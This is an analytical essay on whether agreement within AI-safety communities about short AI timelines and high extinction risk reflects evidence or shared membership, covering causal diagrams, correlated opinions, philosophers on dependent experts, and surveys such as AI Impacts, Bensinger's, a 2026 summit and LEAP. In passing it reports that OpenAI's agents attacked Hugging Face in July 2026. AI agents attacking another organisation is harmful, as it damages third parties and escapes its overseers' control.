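To find out what produced a correlation, researchers often draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Where membership belongs in that diagram determines whether they should adjust for it by comparing members only with members and outsiders only with outsiders.

Membership is a confounder if it causes both beliefs and neither belief causes the other. Suppose a student joins a reading group because his friends are in it. The group reads the *AI 2027* scenario, and he comes to expect AI soon and to worry about it. If many people have acquired the two beliefs this way, a researcher who asks whether expecting AI soon makes people worry should adjust for membership. The adjustment reduces the correlation from 0.36 to zero, which is correct because neither belief causes the other.

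Now suppose that a programmer comes to expect powerful AI soon because a coding agent has started to do her job. She goes to a meetup to learn more, hears why such systems are hard to control, and raises her risk estimate. Her short timeline made her more worried by leading her into the community, so membership is a mediator. A researcher who adjusts for membership removes this indirect effect and may wrongly conclude that timelines have no effect on worry.

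Members may also have seen more evidence than outsiders. Engineers who follow AI closely may be more likely to join, and members may share safety evaluations and incident reports that outsiders never read. If those reports are sound and justify both short timelines and high risk estimates, the correlation reflects learning from evidence. A researcher who adjusts for membership when testing whether evidence changed people's minds would then remove the effect she is looking for.

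Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce an error. *When less conditioning provides better estimates* uses causal diagrams to show this in research on how parents' education affects their children's. If a mother's education influences whom she has children with, adjusting for the father's education creates a spurious association between her education and his other qualities. Something similar could happen in a community concerned with AI, where members with long timelines must have joined for some other reason, perhaps because they are anxious by temperament. They may then be as worried as the members with short timelines, which would make the effect of timelines on worry look smaller than it is.

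A reading group that spreads fashionable opinions and a network that spreads evidence can produce the same survey results, with a correlation of 0.36 overall and zero within each group. Statistics about people's beliefs can't distinguish the two cases. To do that, someone has to read what the members read and judge whether it supports their conclusions.

Membership may also be a result of both beliefs, which would make it a collider. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study Data* gives a medical example. Ear infections and throat infections might be unrelated in the population. But among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, those without an ear infection are more likely to have a throat infection, because they must have had some reason to come.

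In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half expect AI soon. Half of those who expect it soon are worried, and so are half of the rest, so the two beliefs are unrelated. Everyone who holds at least one of the beliefs joins a community that attracts both enthusiasts and worriers. Its members are 250 people with both beliefs, 250 who only expect AI soon and 250 who are only worried. Half of the members with short timelines are worried, but all the members with long timelines are. The correlation among members is −0.5, and a researcher who adjusts for membership would conclude that short timelines make people calmer. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that leaving out a confounder can bias an estimate, and so can adjusting for a collider, such as membership here.

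How much a collider distorts a correlation depends on who joins. If each of two unrelated beliefs triples a person's chance of joining, so that 1% of people with neither belief join, 3% of people with one and 9% of people with both, the beliefs remain uncorrelated among the members. A researcher has to know why people join to determine the direction of the error.

Researchers can also condition on a collider without making any statistical adjustment. *Accounting for biases in survey-based estimates of population attributable fractions*, a paper on health surveys, lists three ways to condition on a variable: controlling for it, splitting the sample by it, and choosing participants in a way that depends on it. Recruiting respondents through a community is an example of the third. Suppose 10,000 people are divided equally among the four combinations of belief, so that the two beliefs are unrelated.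 Of the 2,500 who hold both, 100 join a community, and nobody else does. A survey reaches all 100 members through their mailing list and 100 non-members at random. About 124 of the respondents hold both beliefs and about 25 have each of the other combinations, which gives a correlation of 0.33 even though nobody influenced anyone else's beliefs. Weighting respondents so that members count for 1% of the sample, as they do in the population, removes the correlation.

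### Data that could tell them apart

The most useful thing to measure is what people believed before they joined. Suppose a safety fellowship asks its applicants the two questions from the survey above, and they average 2040 and 6. A year later the fellows average 2035 and 7, the same as other members, while outsiders still average 2050 and 4. On both questions, two-thirds of the gap between members and outsiders existed before the fellowship began. If the rejected applicants also moved from 2040 to 2037 that year, because of the news or for some other reason, the fellowship can account for only two of the remaining five years.

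Such figures would still be hard to interpret. Applicants may write what they think the selectors want to read. The selectors may also have picked applicants whose views were already changing fastest, so the fairest comparison is between people who narrowly got in and people who narrowly missed. The most serious problem is that many applicants will have read LessWrong for years before applying. Their answers may already reflect the community's influence, so a researcher would have to ask when they first came across its writing.

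A panel, a survey that repeatedly asks the same people the same questions, can show the order in which beliefs change. If a short timeline is a reason for worry, someone who shortens her timeline should raise her risk estimate at the same time or soon afterwards, even if she keeps the same friends. Comparing people with their earlier selves also removes the influence of lasting traits such as an anxious temperament. But a dramatic incident can change both beliefs at once, so the best test uses news that bears mainly on one of them, such as a model's unexpectedly high score on a mathematics benchmark. If people shorten their timelines after such a result and their risk estimates then rise, that suggests the first belief supports the second. Researchers should ask for the risk without an end date, or for the risk assuming powerful AI has arrived, because a shorter timeline automatically raises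 the estimated risk by any fixed date.

Researchers can also study people who leave a community. If members only conformed, their beliefs should drift back toward their earlier views after they leave, whereas beliefs based on evidence should persist. But some people leave because they have already changed their minds, so researchers again need to know what they believed before leaving.

Correlations within groups are easier to estimate, because a single survey is enough. A strong correlation among people who have never encountered rationalists, effective altruists or the AI laboratories would be good evidence that membership isn't the whole explanation, although those people might share another influence, such as a newspaper. A correlation near zero among members is harder to interpret. It could mean that the community causes both beliefs, that one belief leads to the other through the community,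 or that members differ too little for a pattern to show.

### When a hundred opinions count as three

Suppose that 100 people in a community give similar risk estimates. How many independent estimates would be worth as much? The usual answer treats each estimate as the truth plus an error. Let every person's error have the same variance, σ², and let any two people's errors have the same correlation, ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

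σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m fully independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 100 people and ρ = 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

| People asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
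| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of consulting each further source can fall very rapidly. They paid particular attention to jointly normal errors. In the table, no number of people can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, the eleventh person adds less than a twentieth of an independent opinion.

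The limit exists because ρ is the share of the error variance that everyone has in common. If 30% of the variance comes from a shared error, averaging more people cancels their individual errors but leaves the shared one. This can happen even if nobody copied anyone else. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. A thousand forecasters who have never met but all rely on the same METR chart are in that position, and a misleading chart would mislead all of them.

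A few outsiders can therefore provide more information than a large community. Suppose 100 people are equally accurate. Ninety-five are community members whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, and the other five have errors that are independent of everyone's. The 95 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent opinions, and the five to five. Weighting all 100 people properly would give the equivalent of about 8.3 independent opinions. A plain average would give only 3.6, because the members' shared error would dominate it.

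The formula assumes that everyone in a community is equally accurate and that each pair of people is equally dependent, which may not be true. It also applies to averages of numerical estimates, and a majority vote can behave differently. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes that dependence can even make a majority vote less reliable than the individual voters, and then tries to estimate how much harm dependence does. For example, suppose that three people answer ten questions. All three are right on four of the questions, and only one person is right on each of the other six, with each person right on two of those six. Each person is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 40% of the time.

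The value of 0.3 is also only an illustration, because nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Measuring it would take many questions whose answers are known, so that researchers could see how often people's errors coincide. Short-range questions about AI progress can provide some, but questions about extinction cannot, and errors on the two kinds of question may not be equally correlated. Researchers also cannot infer ρ from how often people agree, because it depends on whether they tend to be wrong together, and people who are good at something will agree often anyway. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, shows this with two students who are each right five times out of six. They must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never spoken.

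### Does agreement among followers count?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem without the statistics, asking what a layperson should do when experts disagree and more of them are on one side. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows his opinion learns nothing from hearing a follower repeat it. Goldman thinks the same applies to a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically from the same source.

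Goldman's proof uses Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that AI will automate its own research by 2030. Suppose Nina would believe H with probability 80% if it were true and 40% if it were false. Her belief doubles the odds of H, so someone who began at 50% should move to 67%. Her friend Omar agrees with her. The odds now change by a further factor,

P(Omar believes H, given that Nina does and H is true) / P(Omar believes H, given that Nina does and H is false).

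If Omar believes whatever Nina believes, he is certain to agree with her whether H is true or false, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he follows her only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether or not she is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. But if Omar checks Nina's reasoning, and would agree with her 90% of the time if H were true and 60% if it were false, his agreement multiplies the odds of H by 1.5 and raises its probability from 67% to 75%.

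An additional believer therefore adds evidence only if she can catch mistakes. Goldman describes two ways she might do so. She may reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or she may start from the first person's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and find that they fail. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't be inclined to think a layperson should give the creationists more credence.

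David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies Goldman's general principle, because a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate in Portuguese, explain his point with a weather forecast. If sensible people who know a meteorologist's record trust her forecast, their trust is some reason to believe it, because people who are bad at meteorology may be good at judging meteorologists. Andrew Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate change. He argues that even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues' findings, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to rely on.

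Coady is right that a follower's choice of leader is informative, but only up to a limit. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or a bluffer who is right 50% of the time. Her answer to a yes-or-no question then has a 70% chance of being right. If someone who endorses 80% of experts and 40% of bluffers endorses her, that chance rises to 77%. Five such endorsements, made independently, raise it to 89%, but more of them can't raise it past 90%, because they are evidence only that she is an expert, and experts are wrong 10% of the time. If five other forecasters, each with a 70% chance of being right, had instead reached the same answer independently, the chance that the answer is right would be over 99%.

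Endorsements of a forecaster are also weaker evidence if the endorsers took their opinion of her from one another or had no way of judging her. If she has published dated predictions about AI for several years, her followers can check some of them, but they have nothing comparable to check if she has only ever predicted extinction.

Jennifer Lackey went further in attacking the principle in 2013. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about disagreement had agreed that a wholly dependent opinion adds no support, and she argued that no definition of dependence makes this true. Barnett illustrates her argument with a logic exam on which Chad has copied Beth's answer. If Chad double-checked the answer, or at least made sure that Beth was good at logic, his agreement is worth something. If he copied blindly, he would have copied nonsense just as readily. Lackey thinks his opinion then doesn't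 count because he isn't reasoning properly, and so isn't the equal of the people he agrees with. In neither case, she thinks, does the principle explain whether his opinion counts.

Barnett replies that the principle is needed, and that an opinion is dependent if we can predict it from opinions we already have. He imagines that millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, and that one woman judges it by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions say a particular chicken is male, and she says it is female. It would be absurd to be nearly certain that the chicken is male, since the millions were bound to agree with each other and the evidence is one method against another. Yet each of them is as rational and reliable as she is, and they may have discovered the method separately, so Lackey's explanation, that the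 extra opinions come from people who aren't reasoning properly, doesn't work here.

Barnett's test also covers people whose opinions depend on several sources. Someone who polls three good friends and adopts the majority's answer may be the most reliable of the four, but anyone who already knows what the three think learns nothing from her answer. Similarly, a newcomer who reads five well-known AI forecasters and takes their median may hold a better-founded estimate than any of them, but it is still a mistake to count him as a sixth opinion in a survey.

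On this view, agreement between two people can also be stronger evidence than it would be if they were independent. If two experts have complementary strengths and almost never make the same mistake, an answer they both give is very likely to be right. The same goes for habitual opponents who look for reasons to disagree. In Barnett's example, each opponent is right five times out of six and they never make the same error, so whenever they agree, they are right. If a MIRI researcher and a sceptical economist give the same date for powerful AI, that date deserves more weight than if two MIRI researchers had given it.

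The philosophers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Goldman, Lackey and Barnett would all discount someone who only repeats a leader's view, and all would give some weight to someone who checks the leader's argument and could have rejected it. Coady would add some weight for a careful choice of leader, and Barnett's test can allow this as long as nobody knew in advance how that choice would turn out. For the communities around AI, the remaining question is a factual one about how many members check their leaders' arguments and how often checking leads them to reject those arguments.

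### Judging a belief by where it came from

Critics of these communities sometimes dismiss their members' belief in imminent danger on the grounds that members hold it only because their friends do. As it stands, this argument would also discredit most people's belief that human activity is warming the planet. Alves and Posselt point out that most people who know this know it because climate scientists have told them, and couldn't reconstruct the evidence themselves. Their belief is still credible because the scientists' view depends on the evidence, and if the evidence had been different, the scientists would probably have told people something different.

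A better test is whether the person would have ended up with the belief even if it were false. For someone won over by a friend's argument, Barnett suggests asking how likely he was to be convinced if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. We have to answer from what we know about him apart from the fact that he was convinced. His agreement is weak evidence that the argument was good if his friend is charismatic and he always comes round in the end, and stronger evidence if he often rejects her arguments.

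A belief that fails the test loses its weight as evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose a reader's own study of the arguments led her to estimate a 5% risk, and she moved to 20% because a hundred thoughtful people gave high estimates. When she learns that their opinions amount to about three independent ones, she should move partway back towards 5%, but she has no reason to go below it. A critic who concludes from the community's closeness that the risk must be tiny is making a mistake, because that closeness only weakens the evidence for danger.

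Alexandra's discussion of rumours helps to show when a close community's beliefs deserve trust. He objects to Coady's claim that a rumour generally becomes more credible as it spreads, because a group that shares false beliefs finds further false claims plausible and passes them on. But he also cites research finding that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. Colleagues have a stake in the truth, several of them usually know something relevant, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Claims within the AI communities about what a laboratory's next model can do circulate under similar conditions, since some members work there and others can check the claims once the model is released. Nobody in the network has inside knowledge of whether superhuman AI would destroy humanity, so a false claim about that is much less likely to be corrected.

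Sceptics also acquire beliefs from other people. A professor whose department regards AI extinction as science fiction, and who would be embarrassed to raise it with colleagues, would probably have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real. Her low estimate is then no more informative than the high estimate of someone who picked it up from friends in Berkeley. Many people who doubt the danger have never considered it, so a survey that counts their answers as judgements will overstate how much thought lies behind the sceptical majority. Barnett's point about chickens also applies to sceptics. If a thousand commentators all reason that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing, they have mostly applied one method a thousand times, as have a thousand forecasters who extend the same trend line.

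Money can bias either side. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI lab employees who own shares have a reason to think that powerful AI is close and manageable. Staff at nonprofits that work to reduce AI risk have a reason to think that it is close and dangerous. Chip makers and software companies have a reason to play down the danger. Goldman adds that an entire field may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding. He says laypeople will find this hard to detect, and hard to judge even when rival experts outside the field allege it. This is a serious worry about AI safety research, and equally about AI research as a whole, which has far more money at stake.

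Sceptics do have one advantage if they reach similar conclusions for different reasons, because an error in one argument wouldn't necessarily affect the others. For example, Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, whereas Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI achieves in real work. Worried people have the same advantage when one has studied how models behave in safety tests and another has studied how companies behave in a race. But if a hundred people on either side repeat the best-known argument, an error in it affects them all.

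By this test, the most informative opinions come from people who were likely to disagree. A regular LessWrong reader who agrees with *AI 2027* provides little evidence, because that agreement was expected. An engineer who used to mock the subject and now shares the fears in *AI 2027* provides more, and so does a former MIRI donor who has studied the same arguments and concluded that the risk is small. But with thousands of people on each side, some will always change their minds, and journalists will find them. An outsider would need to know how many people moved in each direction, and how many read the same arguments and kept their original view.

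## Surveys that compare community members with other experts

Individual converts don't show how common a belief is among informed people, so we need surveys. In February 2026, the median AI safety leader gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. In December 2024, the median researcher publishing at the main AI conferences gave a 10% chance that AI would cause something similar. The safety leaders also expected human-level AI nine years earlier than the researchers did, or 65 years earlier if we use the researchers' answer to a different question. Differences in question wording, survey timing and recruitment explain part of each gap, and we can estimate how much some of them contribute.

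### Who answered which question

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people inside the community in May 2021. He contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and university centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but didn't ask about timelines. The median estimate was 20% for this loss of value happening through a lack of technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

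The newest community survey included questions about both AI timelines and AI risk. It covers attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

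Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed a much wider group of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts didn't publish the December 2024 answers until September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for this latest round and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

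The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025. Its members are computer scientists, economists, policy professionals and people who work in the AI industry. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, and checks everyone's accuracy as the forecast dates pass.

A team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers, most of which she sorted by hand. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4% in *FAQ*, her defence of the organisation's methods.

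| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance | Median risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | 38% | Not asked | 30% for a drastically less valuable future because AI does not do what its deployers want |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six AI venues | 15% | 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations | 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI |
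| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six AI venues | 10% | 2042 for all tasks, 2098 for all occupations | 10%, same question |
| UCL, published 2025 | 3,718 AI researchers | 4% | – | No probability, but 3% named existential risk as their main worry |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 attendees who shared their answers | Invited group | 2033 for over 90% of jobs | 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 |
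| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts | Standing panel | 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | Different event: death of at least 10% of people |

### The same circle, asked twice

Community surveys can disagree with one another as much as with surveys of outsiders. In 2020, researchers in Oxford put a similar question to 75 people, many of them at the organisations Bensinger later contacted. The respondents' median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's survey, even though the Oxford question covered more causes, including people misusing AI.

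MIRI staff account for only a little of this. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI, and those five had a median of 70%. In the Oxford survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked there. But if we leave out MIRI staff and everyone who gave no employer, Bensinger's median falls only to 26%.

The answer format may have mattered more. The Oxford researchers had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which could have led them to think low numbers were normal. Bensinger's respondents could write any number, and some may have known that he thought the risk was high. His phrase "drastically less than it could have been" also covers futures in which humanity survives and does fairly well. One respondent said the question could mean either that the world is destroyed or that the future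 is great but could have been much better, and tried to give an answer between the two.

Bensinger overestimated how many of his colleagues agreed with him. He predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the chance of permanent, drastic losses from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. When he asked a similar question, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) gave an answer above 10%. He had talked to people there for years, so conversations inside a community may be a poor guide even to that community's own opinion.

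### Nine years or sixty-five

To compare timelines, we first have to choose which of the researchers' dates to compare with the summit's 2033. The summit's question resembles both of AI Impacts' questions, the one about every task and the one about every occupation. It was about jobs, like the occupation question, which produced 2098, but AI needed to master only 90% of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that the choice between AI Impacts' two questions moved the 2023 median by about 69 years. Both dates that researchers gave in December 2024 differ from the summit's date by less than that.

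If 2042 is the right comparison, the gap nearly disappears. Researchers' date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in October 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The last change moved the date five years earlier in fourteen months, and the summit took place another fourteen months later. At the same pace, researchers would have said about 2037 by then. The remaining four years could easily come from asking about 90% of jobs instead of every task.

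If 2098 is the right comparison, the gap is still very large. That date fell by 18 years between the two rounds, and another fall of the same size would only bring it to 2080. The true gap could therefore be anything from almost nothing to nearly half a century, depending on which question is closer to what the summit's attendees had in mind.

The summit's answers are also much closer together. The middle half of its respondents chose dates between 2031 and 2036, whereas in AI Impacts' 2023 survey the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Shared reading could explain this agreement, but so could a clearer question. The summit asked about 90% of jobs, so respondents didn't have to consider the last few, which might not be automated for a century.

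LEAP is a better comparison in one respect, because its experts answered only two or three months after the summit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, the median expert's 50% year for AGI was 2050, 17 years later than the summit's. That date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, and it would be even later without this condition.

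Differences in wording could account for some of those 17 years, though they have opposing effects. LEAP's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a higher standard than the summit's, but it excludes manual work, and several summit respondents said that including manual work had made their dates later. One said their date would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

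Recruitment probably explains more. Someone who thinks AGI is very far away is unlikely to make AI safety a career, let alone become a leader in the field. Researchers who worry about present-day harms but doubt that AGI is imminent often call themselves AI ethicists, and would have little reason to attend a summit on existential security. Some of the summit's agreement on timelines therefore comes from who counts as an AI safety leader.

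### From 10% to 25%

The risk questions differ too. The summit's organisers asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100, without mentioning AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Leaving out such dangers would lower the 25% and narrow the gap. AI Impacts' main question is only about AI but has no end date, so the researchers' 10% includes catastrophes after 2100. Using the same deadline for both questions would lower the 10% and widen the gap.

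Small changes of wording can affect these estimates in unexpected ways. AI Impacts asks three versions of its question, each to a random group of respondents. The general version covers extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI at any time. One narrower version covers only cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI, and the other covers only the next 100 years. The general version includes the other two, so its median should be at least as high as theirs. In 2023 it was 5%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes, while the median for one of the narrower versions was 10%. If wording can double an estimate that should have stayed the same or fallen, a ratio of 2.5 between two differently worded surveys is weak evidence of a difference in belief.

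Time had less effect than the medians suggest. The researchers' median doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, but their mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. Both surveys took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The poll of 103 researchers that Playtech describes took place in early October, after the attack. In it, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% thought it not plausible. These figures can't be converted into a P(doom), but they suggest the worry is common beyond the people invited to the summit.

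The two groups overlap more than their medians suggest. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the researchers' December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. The quartiles at the summit were 14%, 25% and 50%. A quarter of the researchers were therefore at least as worried as the median safety leader, and a quarter of the safety leaders gave 14% or less. The groups differ most clearly at the low end, where no summit respondent gave less than 5% but a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less. Much of the gap between the medians thus comes from the absence of sceptics at the summit, as we would expect of guests who work on reducing the risk.

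Members of the community have made the same complaint. When the organisers published the summit's results, one researcher objected that they had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas, asked them to read memos by central members of that cluster, and then reported their agreement as a finding. An organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature and that many had probably answered before reading any. Another attendee thought that two or three of the field's five main schools were decently represented. If the organiser is right, the memos changed few answers, but his reply doesn't address the complaint about invitations.

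### Does AI Impacts favour alarm?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers think even the 5% median from 2023 is inflated. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and critics suspect that the effective altruism movement's concerns shaped the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

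Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers. She suspects that other busy senior people do the same, which would make the sample younger. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have different worries.

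Grace replies that AI Impacts can easily find funding for this kind of work, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents, who receive about $50 each, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if doing so created an obligation to introduce it. This answers the charge of corruption well but the charge of framing less well, because a group that worries about extinction may write questions about it without being asked. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' views are more varied than people think and that she has written at length against the case for doom.

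Dietterich's objection applies to only some of the risk questions. AI Impacts told respondents to assume human-level machines when it asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, but not when it asked the extinction question that produced the headline figure. The median answer to both questions was the same in 2023. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. A respondent who gives 5% might be thinking of rogue machines, engineered viruses or permanent dictatorship, and AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of that probability refers to literal extinction.

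Respondents may also be bad at giving small probabilities. In an earlier experiment, members of the public gave a 5% chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100. Another group, which saw examples of very unlikely events such as death by lightning and had to answer in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 30 million. AI Impacts replies that somebody who believes in a one-in-a-million risk but feels obliged to write a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also found that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest, whereas more thought should reduce errors with small numbers. This reply is reasonable, but people may think a lot about the subject because they are already worried.

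Non-response is the most common complaint. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15% had responded and that unworried researchers may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by giving the topic in its invitations as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the last mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022 the group tried several combinations of logos, including MIRI's, and found no clear effect on how many people replied, though Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment.

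Researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines had a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is the best check on whether fear of extinction drew people to the survey, because these researchers are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on it for that reason. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough ceiling on how many could have come from the AI safety community.

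We can also estimate how refusals like Dietterich's would affect the median. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. Suppose that this is true, that all of them would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Refusers would then make up 8.5% of the researchers invited in 2023, and the median for the whole field would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of those who replied. According to AI Impacts, that answer was still 5%.

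A general tendency for worried people to reply more often would matter more. In December 2024, 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only 34% of the field would hold that view. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26%. In either case, the median would fall below 10% and the gap with the summit would grow, but double-digit estimates would still not be a fringe opinion among AI researchers.

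There are also biases in the other direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 16% less likely than average to reply in 2023. Those who did reply expected human-level machines sooner and gave higher risk estimates, so a fuller sample would have shown shorter timelines and more worry. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes of either kind, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. AI researchers are also a selected group, since people who expect AI to achieve a great deal are more likely to make it their career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent such optimists.

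Researchers who studied in Asia had, as a group, both shorter timelines and higher risk estimates than their colleagues, though few are likely to have belonged to the communities around Berkeley and Oxford. They may have had other influences in common, but people can evidently hold both views without being involved in LessWrong.

### Experts sorted by profession

LEAP reported no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals. This is surprising if short timelines come mainly from technical knowledge, because computer scientists and industry staff should then expect faster progress than economists. It is equally surprising if each profession has its own standard view. Most of the disagreement is within professions. In the first results, summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% or higher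 chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

LEAP groups people by profession, though, and the communities around AI include people from all four groups. An economist who reads LessWrong daily is in the same group as one who has never heard of it, so LEAP's comparison can't show whether such readers differ from their colleagues. We also can't infer much about the people who run the laboratories from agreement between the average industry employee and the average economist. According to Wladawsky-Berger, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

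LEAP also had trouble with the wording of a question that described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each as the closest match when the time came. The first report presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the experts' probability that it would happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that these are different quantities. An expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress would answer 23%, but so would one who is sure that progress will be moderate and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

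The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, but Wladawsky-Berger's summary still gives the old version. The critics also thought the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who chose it might have expected far less progress than it described.

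Members of the public tend to expect slower AI progress than experts do, but they are also more pessimistic about its effects. On LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median date was 2037, seven years after the experts'. Portfolio adds that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. Yet in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. The Pew survey doesn't measure P(doom), since a person who expects AI to make the country worse may still dismiss the risk of extinction, but it shows that pessimism about AI doesn't always go with short timelines. Superforecasters show the opposite combination. They gave slightly earlier dates than LEAP's experts, but in a 2022 tournament their estimates of extinction risk were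 much lower than those of AI specialists.

### Worries in researchers' own words

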